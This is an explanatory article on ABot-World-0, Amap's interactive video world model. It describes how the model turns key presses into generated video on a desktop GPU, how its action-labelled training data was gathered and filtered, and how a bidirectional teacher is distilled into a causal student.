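# ABot-World-0: an interactive video world model that runs on one desktop GPU

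## What ABot-World-0 is and what was released

An interactive world model is a neural network that generates video in short stretches, basing each stretch on the video so far and the controls the user is holding down. The result looks like a video game, but the program has no game engine, map, 3D scenery or written rules for what happens when somebody walks into a wall.

ABot-World-0 is an interactive video world model with 5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). It runs on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card for desktop computers. It comes from AMAP CV Lab, the computer vision group of Amap, Alibaba's mapping and navigation platform. The lab also works on road maps for self-driving cars, on robots and on 3D reconstruction. Some of the model's training video comes from Amap's own scans of streets.

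### What a session looks like

A session starts from a text prompt and a picture that serves as the first frame. If the user wants to steer a visible character, the model also takes reference pictures of that character. YiYiXu, who converted the model for Hugging Face's Diffusers library as *ABot-World-0-5B-LF*, asks for five: the head, left side, right side, front and back.

The user controls the video with eight keys. W, A, S and D move the character, or the camera if there is no character, and I, J, K and L rotate the camera. The video continues until the user ends the session. *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* (ABot-World Team, 2026) reports a top speed of 16 frames per second and a delay of 1.2 seconds between a key press and the first frame that responds to it, which a player used to ordinary games will notice.

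The model also generates effects that the keys don't specify. In examples the team selected, a person walking through snow leaves footprints that remain, and a wall stops the camera in a first-person view. The network learned these effects from video and nobody programmed them, so there is no guarantee that another wall would also stop the camera.

### From a key press to twelve frames

The software records which keys are pressed as a list of eight zeros and ones, in the order W, A, S, D, I, J, K, L. Holding W to walk straight ahead gives 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0, and pressing L as well, to turn while walking, gives 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 1. The list contains no angle, distance or position on a map, so the network has to learn from its training video how far one frame of L should turn the view.

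The other half of the input is the video itself. At the model's resolution of 1280 × 704, one frame has about 900,000 pixels with three colour values each, so twelve frames come to more than 32 million numbers. Most of these are redundant, since neighbouring pixels tend to match and one frame differs little from the next. A variational autoencoder (VAE) exploits this redundancy with two networks trained together. An encoder compresses video into a much smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder turns the grid back into pictures. In ABot-World-0, each grid represents four consecutive video frames and is called a latent frame. It holds enough information for the decoder to rebuild the four frames with little visible loss, though a person couldn't view it directly. The model generates only latent frames, which the decoder turns into pictures at the end.

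The software joins the eight-number keyboard lists for every four video frames into one list of 32 numbers, so that each latent frame has its own list. If W and L are held down throughout, the list has eight ones and 24 zeros. A small network called an adapter then spreads the list over a grid of the same shape as the main network's input, and the software adds the two grids number by number. Every part of the picture therefore contains information about the turn before the main network begins.

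That main network is a diffusion transformer (DiT). In diffusion training, the developers add a measured amount of random noise to latent frames from real video and adjust the network until it can recover the clean frames. To generate new frames, the network starts from pure noise. The first pass turns the noise into a rough guess at a scene, and further passes sharpen it, a process called denoising. Ordinary diffusion models need many passes, which is too slow for live control, so much of ABot-World-0's training went into reducing that number to a few.

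"Transformer" refers to the network's internal design. The DiT cuts the latent frames into small patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. Tokens exchange information through an operation called attention. From each token the network computes three further lists: a query, a key and a value. (These keys have nothing to do with the keyboard.) It compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* it is allowed to draw on, and turns the match into a weight:

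weight(*i*, *j*) = softmax over *j* of (query*ᵢ* · key*ⱼ* / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the lists, and the softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. Token *i* then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. In the turning example, a patch on the left side of the new view can give large weights to patches from a moment ago that show the same shopfront, so the shopfront keeps its colour as it moves across the screen. No earlier patches show the strip of street that comes into view at the other edge, so the network has to generate something plausible there.

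The keys and values of earlier frames do not change when new frames arrive, so the software saves them in graphics memory, in a KV cache, instead of recomputing them each time. A cache of the full history would grow until the card ran out of memory, so ABot-World-0 keeps only a window of recent frames and discards the oldest as new ones come in. Memory use then stays the same however long the session lasts. But once a street has dropped out of the window, no record of it remains, and a user who walks round the block may come back to a different street. The team lists persistent scene memory among its plans for future work. The character stays more consistent than the scenery because the reference pictures pass through the same VAE and their tokens remain available for the whole session.

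The DiT denoises three latent frames at a time, called a chunk, and the decoder turns each chunk into 12 video frames, or three quarters of a second at 16 frames per second. If the user presses L while the DiT is generating a chunk, the turn starts in the next one. The DiT must denoise that next chunk and the decoder must convert all of it before the first frame of the turn appears on screen. The new latent frames then join the cache, and the software reads the keyboard again before starting another chunk.

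### Whole clips, chunks and drift

Most video generators do not work in chunks. They produce a whole clip at once, with attention running in both directions in time, so that the network can settle frame 10 with the help of frame 50. Written as a probability, such a model learns

p(frames 1 to *T* | first frame, keys for frames 1 to *T*, prompt and reference pictures).

This tends to give smooth motion and consistent objects. It is useless for live control, because the model needs the keys for the whole clip before it can start. The user who turned halfway down the street would have had to announce the turn at the beginning. A model for interactive use has to learn a different quantity:

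p(next chunk | frames so far, keys for the next chunk, prompt and reference pictures).

A model that uses only the past in this way is called causal. The ABot-World Team first trained a slow model that works in both directions, the bidirectional teacher. It then trained a causal student to match the teacher's quality while generating the video in order and in fewer denoising steps. Training one model on the output of another is called distillation. The student is the model that people can download.

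Generating chunks in order allows errors to accumulate. If the brickwork comes out slightly too red and soft in the chunk where the camera turns, the system has no real wall to check it against. The network continues what came before, so in the next chunk it continues a wall that is slightly too red and soft, and adds a small error of its own. An hour of video at 16 frames per second takes 4,800 chunks, each built on the ones before it.

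The errors compound. A causal model usually learns from real footage, in which the history is always clean, so its own damaged output is unlike anything it was trained on. The further a session moves from familiar material, the worse the next prediction is likely to be. Researchers call this gap between training and use exposure bias, and they call the gradual decline it produces drift. On screen, drift can appear as falling picture quality, a character whose face or clothes change, or motion that slows until the picture freezes. One common remedy is to keep referring the model back to its first frame. This keeps the picture steady, but the ABot-World Team argues that too much of it restricts movement and prevents new scenery from appearing. The team's own solution is a final training stage called LongForcing, in which a teacher model with a longer time span corrects long runs of the student's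 output. In August, Amap announced a 24-hour session, which it credits to new training, in *ABot-World-0 Sustains 24 Hours of Interactive Inference on a Single Consumer GPU* (2026).

### Earlier models, and the problem left for a desktop

The first well-known step towards models of this sort was Genie, in 2024. It learned to generate playable environments from online recordings of games. These recordings rarely show which buttons the player pressed, so Genie had to infer a set of actions from changes in the picture. The ABot-World Team instead used real key presses wherever it could get them, partly because a user at a keyboard gives the model the same input.

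Two other early systems were Oasis, which the companies Decart and Etched released in 2024, and GameNGen, which was 
presented in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*. GameNGen generates one frame at a time. This gives the quickest response, since a key press can affect the very next frame, but every frame needs a full round of denoising. ABot-World-0 generates frames in chunks, so each round of denoising covers several frames. This allows a higher frame rate but adds a delay before the user's input takes effect.

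Google DeepMind followed with Genie 2 later in 2024 and Genie 3 in 2025, with increasingly capable environments that ran in real time. Other developers released models that anyone could download. One of these, LingBot-World, came with public code and weights and supported sessions lasting minutes, with a delay of under a second at 16 frames per second. Its successor, LingBot-World 2.0, appeared in the same month as ABot-World-0. Gao et al. (2026) describe it as having no limit on session length and running 720p video at 60 frames per second. So by July 2026 live control and long sessions were not new, and ABot-World-0 was not the fastest model.

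The remaining problem was running such a model on one desktop card. The first LingBot-World has 14 billion parameters, which take up 28 GB at the usual 16 bits each and leave little of an RTX 5090's 32 GB for generating video. Using a smaller model helps but isn't enough, since the ABot-World Team's unoptimized version with 5 billion parameters still ran out of memory on the card. The team lists four problems that a local system has to solve together: finding video with reliable action labels, handling both camera and character control, preventing drift, and running everything at interactive speed on hardware people can buy. The list also describes what the team did, so it isn't a neutral survey of the field. The hardware point is still fair, because a model that responds quickly in a data centre may be unusable for someone with a single card.

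### The release, from July to September 2026

On 9 July 2026, before the paper came out, the lab published the causal student on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the name ABot-World-0-5B-LF. According to the model card, AMAP CV Lab's *ABot-World* (2026), the lab released the code for running the model, a browser interface for local use and an online playground on the same day.

Amap opened the playground for public testing on 14 July under the name ABot-World Studio. TechNode reported that the Studio combines interactive video with 3D Gaussian splatting, which stores a scene as small, soft-edged coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any angle. The 3D scenes come from a sister model called ABot-3DWorld-0, so press reports about "ABot-World" may refer to either model or to the website.

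The technical report, *ABot-World-0* (2026), followed on 21 July, according to its Hugging Face page. Until then, people had been able to run the model for twelve days without a full account of how the lab had trained it. In August, YiYiXu's conversion let people run the model through Diffusers. That version takes one keyboard list per chunk and saves video at 12 frames per second, so each chunk lasts one second.

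### What is open and what is not

Amap (2026) wrote in its press release that the weights, code and guides for the ABot-World series "have been partially open-sourced", and a list of the parts confirms this. Two days earlier, Gasgoo's *Amap Launches ABot-World Studio, a General World Model Development Platform* (2026), a report from a site that covers the Chinese car industry, had wrongly called the series "fully open source".

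| Part | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Causal student (weights) | Public, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Inference code and local interface | Public, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, the base model | Public, as a separate earlier release |
| Technical report | Public since 21 July |
| Bidirectional teacher | On the July roadmap; no known release |
| Training code | Not on the July roadmap; no known release |
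| Training data | Not on the July roadmap; no known release |

The Apache licence lets people use, change and redistribute the software, including commercially, as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices. The lab started from another team's open model, Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, a general video generator that takes text and a picture as input, and retrained it to respond to key presses. YiYiXu found that the VAE and text encoder in the release are byte-for-byte identical to the Wan2.2 originals, so the lab's own contribution to the download is mostly one file, the retrained DiT.

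With these parts, anyone who has the card can run the model, inspect it and adapt it. Repeating the training is harder, because its last stage depends on a teacher model that outsiders do not have. A developer who wanted to add a ninth key, such as one for jumping, would need new labelled video and would probably have to train a new teacher before distilling a new student. The training data are the least likely part to be released. The team writes that its reconstructed street scenes derive from "proprietary, non-public assets", and the largest share of the footage comes from big-budget commercial games, whose publishers also hold rights.

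Entries are marked "no known release" where no news of a release was found, so a quiet upload to the lab's pages could have been missed. It is also unclear how much the download has changed since July. Amap's August announcement described an "updated" ABot-World-0 that was still open-source and available on Hugging Face and a platform called Reactor. This suggests that people who downloaded the model in the first weeks may have a different version from the one used for the 24-hour session.

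No successor to ABot-World-0 was known as of early December 2026. Amap's newest world model, ABot-Earth 0.7, launched on 10 September and belongs to a separate line. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *从星球到街景一键生成！高德新世界模型来了，消费级显卡可跑* (2026), it builds a 3D city scene about a kilometre across from a satellite image or a text description, in roughly ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. The scene is made with Gaussian splatting and has fixed geometry, so a street is still there when the user returns to it.

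## Gathering video labelled with actions

To learn what the W key does, a model needs video with a record of when W was held down. Hardly any video has one. The internet is full of footage of streets, forests and interiors, but people filming real places don't move the camera with a keyboard. Software can log every key press in a game, but the footage all looks like that game. A simulator gives the camera's exact position in every frame, but somebody has to plan where the camera goes.

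*Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* combines video from games, simulators and the internet. Every frame has a label in the same format, the list of eight zeros and ones described above. These labels are more reliable for some sources than for others.

Some internet video does show key presses, because some players overlay their inputs on the screen. *NitroGen* (2026), a game-playing model from Nvidia, was trained on 40,000 hours of this video from more than 1,000 games, labelled by a second model that reads the overlays. This is all game footage, though, so it doesn't help with real streets.

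### Games and simulated scenes

Games are the largest source and have the most reliable labels, because software reads the controls directly from the running game instead of guessing them from the picture. The software plays through games that involve exploring open worlds, driving in cities and riding horses, some in first person and some in third, and records video at 1920 × 1080. A conversion step then translates each game's controls into the eight shared keys. The team does not name the games or publish the translation.

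The simulated footage comes from two kinds of 3D scene. Some run in Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine. Others are Gaussian-splatting copies of real places, which the lab reconstructs from Amap's aerial photographs and street scans, sometimes guided by laser measurements. The team cites *ABot-3DWorld 0* (2026) for the reconstruction software. That paper presents a sister model that turns text, images or video into Gaussian-splatting scenes.

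A program then plans a camera route through the scene. It either generates a geometric path through a series of points or imports a path recorded on a real device, including camera shake and repeated looks around a room. It checks the route for collisions before rendering any video. Planned routes are useful because real footage is repetitive. The Robbyant Team, which made LingBot-World, points out in *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026) that simple forward motion often dominates such footage.

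Nobody presses keys in a simulated scene, so the software records the camera's position in each frame and calculates which keys would have moved it that way. The team uses the same calculation for internet video, where the camera positions are only estimates.

### Working out the keys from camera movement

The internet footage includes driving videos, walking tours and aerial shots. The pipeline cuts it into clips at scene changes. A program then estimates the camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation, from how things shift between frames. The team chooses the program to suit the scene, since a busy street and an empty corridor cause different problems, but doesn't name the programs.

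Suppose the video runs at 30 frames per second and the person filming is walking, with the camera pointing 30° north of east. On the ground, the camera's own axes are

forward = (cos 30°, sin 30°) = (0.87, 0.50)

right = (sin 30°, −cos 30°) = (0.50, −0.87)

where the first number is the east component and the second the north component. Between two frames the camera moves 4 cm east and 3 cm north. Projecting this movement onto the two axes gives

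forward movement = 4 × 0.87 + 3 × 0.50 = 5.0 cm

rightward movement = 4 × 0.50 − 3 × 0.87 = −0.6 cm

so the person walked 5 cm forward and drifted 6 mm to the left. A threshold then decides whether each movement counts as a key press. The ABot-World Team doesn't give its thresholds, but *FrameMorrow* (2026), a paper on generating long videos, uses a fifth of the clip's median speed for movement and 2° per second for turning. If the median here is 5 cm per frame, the threshold is 1 cm. The forward movement passes it and W goes on. The drift does not, so A stays off. If the camera also turned 0.2° to the right between the frames, that is 6° per second, and L goes on. The label is 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 1, for walking ahead while turning right.

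Now suppose the pose program misplaces the second camera position by about 6 mm, so that the movement appears to be 3.7 cm east and 3.5 cm north. The forward part is still 5.0 cm, but the leftward part is now 1.2 cm, which is over the threshold, so A turns on and the label becomes 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 1. The network would learn from this frame that W and A together mean walking almost straight ahead. Enough labels like this would weaken the effect of A when a user presses it.

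The rule used in *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a benchmark from the same lab, would have avoided this mistake. It first checks whether the camera moved far enough in any direction, then switches on each key whose direction lies within 60° of the movement. The mistaken movement is about 77° away from "left", so A would stay off. However, the rule would also miss a real drift of, say, 20° to the left. The benchmark uses this rule to score generated video, and the team doesn't say whether it labelled its training data the same way.

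Noise matters more when the camera hardly moves, because a slight wobble can look like a key press and a slow walk can look like standing still. *Infinite-World* (2026), which describes another interactive model, uses two thresholds to deal with this. Movement below the lower one counts as no action, movement above the upper one counts as an action, and anything in between is labelled "uncertain". This would not have helped with the walker above, whose direction was wrong even though the overall speed was clear enough.

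The size of a movement is also hard to measure, because poses estimated from ordinary video often have no fixed scale. A camera moving through a street can produce the same pictures as one moving through a small model of it, so a threshold in centimetres is meaningless until the scale is known. *Matrix-Game 3.5* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converts the poses to metres using a network that estimates depth. *FrameMorrow* avoids the problem by dividing by the clip's median speed. Either way, the finished label doesn't include speed, so a car and a pedestrian both get a plain W.

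Even perfect poses do not reveal which keys a player pressed. If a player holds W against a wall, the game's log records W while the view stays still, and a model can learn from this that walls stop people. A label based on movement would show no key pressed, so the model would learn from the clip only that the view stays still when nobody presses anything. The model could therefore have learned from game logs that a wall stops the camera, as one does in the team's selected example, but it could hardly have learned this from walking tours.

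### WorldExplorer

The games can be played by people, scripts or trained agents. Human players behave naturally, but they are expensive and their recordings are fragmented. Scripts can run day and night but only do what their programmers thought of. Trained agents can explore with a purpose, but they may stay in a small area or find ways to earn their training reward without exploring. The team built a system called WorldExplorer to avoid these problems, and uses it for both games and simulated scenes.

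Its navigation agent first looks for places it has not visited. If it finds none, it searches nearby areas, and if that fails, it walks forward while checking for collisions. The agent needs a navigation mesh, a map of the surfaces a character can walk on.

While the agent moves, parallel processes record the video, the camera's position, rotation and lens settings, the controls and the state of the game. Timestamps align these records to within 33 milliseconds, so at 30 frames per second a label can be off by almost one frame. This hardly matters while a key stays down, but the frame in which the agent presses or releases it may get the wrong label. *Matrix-Game 3.0* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed this error from its Unreal footage by saving the picture, camera pose and action in the same engine update step.

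Task templates determine what the agent does in a session. They cover ordinary navigation, free exploration, looking at landmarks, and situations that rarely come up by chance. Each template can vary the place, weather, time of day, traffic, viewpoint and type of vehicle.

The templates also allow the collection to be adjusted using training results. One component tracks how well the model performs in each category, and another looks for combinations of scene and action where it performs badly. A third then changes how often the agent uses each template. If the model were poor at walking backwards in the rain, for example, WorldExplorer would collect more video of that. Every category keeps a minimum share, because a network can lose a skill if it is no longer trained on the type of material that taught it.

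This is a sensible design, but the team reports no experiment that isolates its effect, such as training one model on data collected with the loop and another on the same amount collected in fixed proportions. The team also doesn't describe any weakness that the loop found and corrected. The loop can only shift effort among existing templates and settings, and it cannot create new internet video.

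### Removing bad clips

Recorded gameplay contains a lot of material that would teach the model the wrong thing, such as menus, loading screens and characters falling through the ground. The team runs 14 checks in three stages, with the faster ones first so the slower ones have less to process. It groups the checks into six categories (file integrity, visual validity, geometric consistency, game state, agreement between actions and video, and metadata) but doesn't list all 14.

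| Stage | Fault | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Files | Missing files, mismatched frame counts, wrong resolution, dropped frames | The pipeline rejects the clip |
| 2. Content | Menus, pop-ups, loading screens, rendering faults | The pipeline removes the affected part |
| 2. Content | Sudden vertical jumps, camera passing through objects | The pipeline removes the affected part |
| 2. Content | Deaths, cutscenes, edges of the map | The pipeline removes the affected part |
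| 2. Content | Action labels that don't match the video | The pipeline removes the affected part |
| 2. Content | Third-person character hard to see | The clip stays but may count for less |
| 3. Metadata | Weak agreement between actions and camera poses, colour shifts | The clip stays but may count for less |

The file checks are strict because if the recorder drops one frame, every later label belongs to the wrong picture. In the second stage, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes pictures and text as input, checks for menus and other things that are easy to see but hard to define in code.

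The team uses agreement between actions and movement both to remove clips and to score them. The difficult case is again the player who holds W against a wall, because the keys and the camera disagree even though the label is correct and the clip is valuable. A lower weight would at least keep the clip in the training data. The team doesn't say how much disagreement leads to removal instead of a lower weight.

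Qian and colleagues are stricter and keep a clip only if it passes every test. Their scoring was biased towards clips in which the camera hardly moved, which would have filled the training data with video in which little happens. Such video is no use for training a model that people steer, so they added a measure that gives higher scores to clips in which the camera covers more ground. The ABot-World Team doesn't mention this bias or say how many clips its own filters remove.

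### Captions and pictures of the character

A VLM also writes a caption for each remaining clip, covering the setting, weather, light and notable events but deliberately leaving out camera movement. If a caption included "the camera turns left past a red door", the network could infer the turn from either the caption or the J key during training, and it might come to rely on the caption. In a live session the text doesn't describe the next turn, so a network that relied on captions would respond poorly to the keyboard.

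Captions for game clips begin with a marker that identifies the game, so that the network can learn each game's visual style separately. The VLM also tags each clip with details such as weather, time of day and viewpoint. The team uses these tags to balance the training data, so that sunny afternoons, for instance, don't dominate it.

For third-person clips, the pipeline also prepares reference pictures of the character by finding frames with a clear view and cropping the character from the front, back, left and right. Another program then completes the face to produce a frontal portrait. This makes five pictures, the same number that users supply for YiYiXu's version. Since third-person games mostly show the character from behind, the program may generate parts of the face that the clip never shows.

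### How two other open models got their data

Matrix-Game 3.0 uses a similar mixture of sources but labels game footage differently. Wang and colleagues steer characters with software added to the game, then infer W, A, S and D from changes in the character's position, using the same projection as in the example above. The positions come from the game itself, so there is no estimation noise, but a character stuck against a wall would still be labelled with no movement key. The real footage comes from four existing datasets. Some already included camera poses, but the datasets followed different conventions, so Wang and colleagues estimated all the poses again with one program.

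For LingBot-World, the Robbyant Team recorded users' inputs in games, as the ABot-World Team did, and used a program called MegaSAM to estimate poses for ordinary video. The LingBot-World recordings also include people picking up objects, opening doors and fighting. ABot-World-0 has no keys for these actions, so a user cannot request them from the keyboard even if its game footage contains them.

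Wang and colleagues name five of their games, including *Grand Theft Auto V* and *Cyberpunk 2077*, and their four real-world datasets. The ABot-World Team doesn't say how many clips or hours of video it collected, and the only detail it gives about the mix is that games make up the largest part. If ABot-World-0 generates a convincing real street, readers therefore can't tell how much of that comes from internet video, from Amap's scans, or from what Wan2.2 had learned before the lab began.

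## Training the model to follow the keyboard and generate in order

The base model, Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, can generate a convincing video of a street from a picture and a line of text, but its developers didn't train it on key presses, so it doesn't connect the W key with walking. The ABot-World Team first trained the model to follow key presses while it still generated whole clips at once, then converted it to generate video in order.

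This splits a hard problem into two steps. With access to the whole clip, the slow model first learns what the keys do. The conversion then has to preserve that skill while removing access to later frames and most of the denoising passes.

### The bidirectional teacher

The teacher has to learn the first of the two distributions given earlier, the one for a whole clip. It does this by learning to turn noise into clips that fit the first frame, the keys, the prompt and the reference pictures, without computing a probability.

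The Wan models learn this by flow matching, a form of diffusion training that Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Forcing*, also use. In each training step, the software takes clean latent frames x from a real clip, draws random noise ε of the same size, and mixes the two:

z_s = (1 − s) x + s ε

The noise level s runs from 0 (clean video) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the conditions, and has to predict ε − x, the direction from the clean video to the noise.

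If one number in the latent frame has a clean value of 2, the noise is −1 and s is 0.5, then the mixture is 0.5 and the correct prediction is −3. Following that direction back for the remaining half of the path gives 0.5 − 0.5 × (−3) = 2, the clean value. With real video, the network can't predict the target exactly, because many different clean clips could have produced the same noisy mixture. Its best prediction is an average over all of them. A small step in that average direction leaves a slightly cleaner mixture, which fewer clips could have produced. The network then predicts again from there, so ordinary diffusion needs many passes.

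The keys narrow down the candidates. A blurred street could slide left or right across the screen, but if L is on, the camera is turning right and the street should slide left. A network that uses L makes smaller errors than one that ignores it, so the network learns to use it during training.

The team adjusted all 5 billion parameters at this stage instead of freezing the base model and training a small addition to it. The paper mentions "long-sequence training" and "temporal augmentation" but doesn't explain either, and it doesn't give the clip lengths, number of training steps or computing power used. Anyone repeating the work would have to find workable values by experiment.

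### Encoding the keys for one chunk

Suppose a recording contains 12 frames in which the player holds W throughout and presses L as well from frame 7 onwards. The list for each of the first six frames is 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0, and for each of the last six it is 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 1. If a_t is the list for video frame *t*, the joined list for latent frame *τ* is

ã_τ = (a_{4τ−3}, a_{4τ−2}, a_{4τ−1}, a_{4τ})

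This is the latent frame's action token. The example has three of them:

| Latent frame | Video frames | Keys held | Positions that contain a 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1–4 | W | 1, 9, 17, 25 |
| 2 | 5–8 | W, with L from frame 7 | 1, 9, 17, 24, 25, 32 |
| 3 | 9–12 | W and L | 1, 8, 9, 16, 17, 24, 25, 32 |

Joining the lists preserves the timing. If the software averaged them instead, the network would receive 0.5 for L in latent frame 2 whether the turn began or ended halfway through.

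Mixed tokens like the second one occur in recordings, but not in live sessions with the Diffusers version, which takes one keyboard list per chunk. The software checks the player's current action only once per chunk, according to *Add the ABot-World streaming/interactive blockset*, a note on a code change in the diffusers library. A quick tap on L therefore becomes a turn that lasts a whole chunk, or has no effect if the key is up again when the software checks.

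The base model determines how many tokens the picture takes up. *Wan2.2 TI2V 5B*, the model card from its developers, gives the VAE's compression as 16 × 16 × 4, meaning 16 times in height and width and four times in time. A frame of 1280 × 704 pixels becomes a grid of 80 × 44 positions. The DiT groups these into patches of 2 × 2 and makes each patch a token, which gives

(80 / 2) × (44 / 2) = 40 × 22 = 880 tokens per latent frame

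and 2,640 tokens per chunk. Each token covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels over four frames of video. This also explains the unusual height of the picture, because 720 is not a multiple of 32 and 704 is. *Wan2.2 TI2V 5B, GGUF (mirror)*, a repackaged copy of the base model, lists 1280 × 704 and its upright version as the only supported sizes. It also requires clips of 4k + 1 frames, because the VAE gives the first frame a latent frame of its own and then compresses the rest in fours. The teacher's clips have the same structure, with a starting picture that needs no action and then *T* frames that do.

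### Adding the keys to the picture

The adapter has to apply an action token, which has 32 numbers and no location, to all 880 picture tokens of a latent frame. Its design comes from camera-control models, whose input differs from pixel to pixel. For key presses, the software presumably copies the same 32 numbers to every pixel.

The adapter then shrinks this large grid in two steps. An operation called PixelUnshuffle gathers each block of 16 × 16 pixels into one position, which matches the VAE's compression and leaves a grid of 80 × 44. A convolution, a small filter that slides across the grid, then merges each 2 × 2 group of positions into one, which leaves 40 × 22. Further convolution layers refine the result. The addition itself is

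ẑ = PatchEmbed(z) + F_ψ(ã)

where z stands for the noisy latent frames, PatchEmbed cuts them into patches and turns each into a token, F_ψ is the adapter with its trained parameters ψ, and ẑ is what enters the DiT.

The same key input applies to the whole picture, so the adapter adds nearly the same numbers to all 880 tokens. But the correct motion depends on where an object is on the screen. When the camera moves forward, objects on the left move further left and objects on the right move further right. The DiT has to determine this motion from each token's position.

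Other models add the controls in different ways. *WorldCam* (2026) describes a model that also packs the controls of several video frames into each latent frame, but adds them again after every self-attention layer. *EchoWM* (2026) notes that the LingBot-World models use adaptive layer normalization (AdaLN), in which the control signal determines how much the network scales and shifts its internal values. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) lists further methods for robot models, including several in which video tokens use information from action tokens through attention.

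The ABot-World Team argues that key presses are unambiguous and already line up with the frames, so a more elaborate method is unnecessary. It says that adding them once, at the network's input, provides reliable control and changes little in the pretrained network. The argument is plausible, but the team didn't test its adapter against another method.

The best outside evidence comes from *World-in-Context* (2026), a paper from another Alibaba group whose model takes the controls as separate tokens in the attention sequence. This 5-billion-parameter model scored 81.5 on the navigation part of WBench, a benchmark for steerable video models. Zing-0.5, which is the same size and adds its controls as ABot-World-0 does, scored 81.0. The models differ in much besides the injection method, so the scores don't settle which method is better, but they show that simple addition can support good navigation.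 *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026) similarly reports that, in a robot video model combining several methods, the additive path still provided useful control after the modulation path was removed.

The eight-key list doesn't specify whether W moves a character or the camera, so the network has to infer this from the pictures and the prompt. *World-in-Context* tested a separate token for the viewpoint. A model given only a text description of the viewpoint successfully switched between first and third person during a video in 6.25% of test cases. With the token, the rate rose to 37.5%, even though every training clip stayed in one view. Further training on 500 clips that contained a switch raised it to 93.8%. The improvement matters little to a user who stays in one view throughout a session.

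### Keys, camera paths and learned actions

Key presses are one of three common ways to control such a model. A second is to give it the camera's path as a series of poses, each with three numbers for position and three for orientation. Many models convert each pose into a description of the line of sight through each part of the picture. A line from the camera's position **o** in direction **d** is described by the six numbers in **o** × **d** and **d**, called Plücker coordinates. These give the network exact geometry, whereas a key only indicates a direction.

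The ABot-World Team objects to using poses in long sessions because poses usually refer to a fixed starting point. A user who walks straight ahead at 1.5 metres per second for an hour ends up 5.4 km from that point, and a model trained on short clips has never received a position like that. The keyboard list is still 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 after an hour, as it was in the first second, and only 256 lists are possible however long the session lasts.

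Pose-based models can avoid large numbers by measuring poses from a more recent point. *WorldCam*, for example, measures them from the first frame of the current window. The team says that periodically moving the reference point can cause inconsistencies between one stretch of video and the next, but gives no measurements to support this.

*EchoWM* raises a different objection to keys: their meaning depends on the controller and the game. W might mean walking in one game and running in another. Its model accepts either keys or poses and converts both to the same kind of relative camera path. The objection applies to ABot-World-0, whose labels don't include speed.

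*World-in-Context* compares versions of its model trained on actions only, on camera paths only, and on both, using WBench scenes without a visible character. The actions-only version followed movement commands better than the camera-only version, by 6.5 points for translation and 3.9 for rotation, but its pictures sometimes contained artifacts. The camera-only version kept the scene's geometry more consistent, by 2.1 points, but often didn't travel far enough. The version trained on both had the highest rotation accuracy (90.6) and the most consistent geometry (90.8).

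These results fit the choice of keys for a model meant to respond to a player, but suggest that ABot-World-0 gives up some scene stability. The match isn't exact because the "actions" in that experiment included the size of each movement as well as the keys. An on-or-off list of keys contains less information and might do worse.

The third option is to have a network learn its own action labels from video. One network compresses the change between two frames into a short code, and another predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. For the prediction to be accurate, the code has to capture what changed, such as a turn of the camera. Developers can then train on any video, without key presses or camera poses. *RynnWorld-Latent* uses such codes in pretraining to combine video of robots with incompatible controls. The version without this pretraining did worse on every measure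 of video prediction, though the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the codes from the benefit of more video.

A desktop user can't enter learned codes with a keyboard. *OnlyAct* (2026) addresses this with a small table that translates each action into a code. Each entry starts as the average code of the clips known to show that action. Because the codes already organize most kinds of movement, a modest amount of labelled video is enough. The ABot-World Team avoided this translation step by using keys from the start, but it had to estimate key presses for all its internet video.

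### Keeping the character's appearance

In a third-person session, the window of recent frames may not contain everything the network needs to draw the character. If she wears a red jacket with a white zip and the user steers her away from the camera for two minutes, no frame in the window will still show the zip. When she turns round, the network may generate a different jacket front unless it has further information. The ABot-World Team calls this gradual change of appearance identity drift.

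The reference-character memory addresses this by placing the tokens of the reference pictures before the video tokens. When the character turns round, the tokens for her chest can attend strongly to those of the front picture, where the zip is still white.

The network must not mistake these pictures for moments in the session. It gets its sense of time from rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. For a query and a key of two numbers each, the match becomes

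query*ᵢ* · key*ⱼ* = |query*ᵢ*| |key*ⱼ*| cos(φ + ω(*i* − *j*))

where *i* and *j* are the two positions in time, φ is the angle between the query and the key before the rotation, and ω is the amount of rotation per step. The match depends on how far apart in time the two tokens are. If the front portrait had position 3, the network could treat it as the fourth latent frame of the video and generate motion that leads into or out of it. The team gives the reference tokens fixed negative positions, while the video starts at zero. This puts the pictures on a part of the time axis that no video frame ever uses.

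Video tokens attend to reference tokens, but not the other way round. If reference tokens also attended to video tokens, and the jacket had drifted towards orange, some of the orange would enter the reference tokens and the network would lose its only record of the original red. One-way attention keeps the references unchanged. It should also save computation, since the software can compute the references' keys and values once and reuse them.

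The memory stores how the character looked in the reference pictures, so if she falls into a muddy river, it probably pulls her appearance back towards clean clothes. It also makes the sequence longer. The team doesn't give the size of the reference pictures, but at full frame size five of them would add 4,400 tokens, more than the 2,640 in a whole chunk. The team also didn't publish a comparison of the model with and without the memory, so it's unclear how much identity drift the memory prevents.

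### Teacher forcing

The finished teacher follows the keys but is far too slow for live use. *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports speeds for an earlier system, CausVid. Its bidirectional teacher took 219 seconds to generate 128 frames and showed nothing until all were finished. The causal student showed its first frames after 1.3 seconds and continued at 9.4 frames per second.

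The conversion of ABot-World-0 begins with a copy of the bidirectional teacher's weights. The first step is teacher forcing, a term from older work on sequence models. It means that during training the model continues the true sequence instead of its own output. The "teacher" in this term is the real footage, not the bidirectional teacher.

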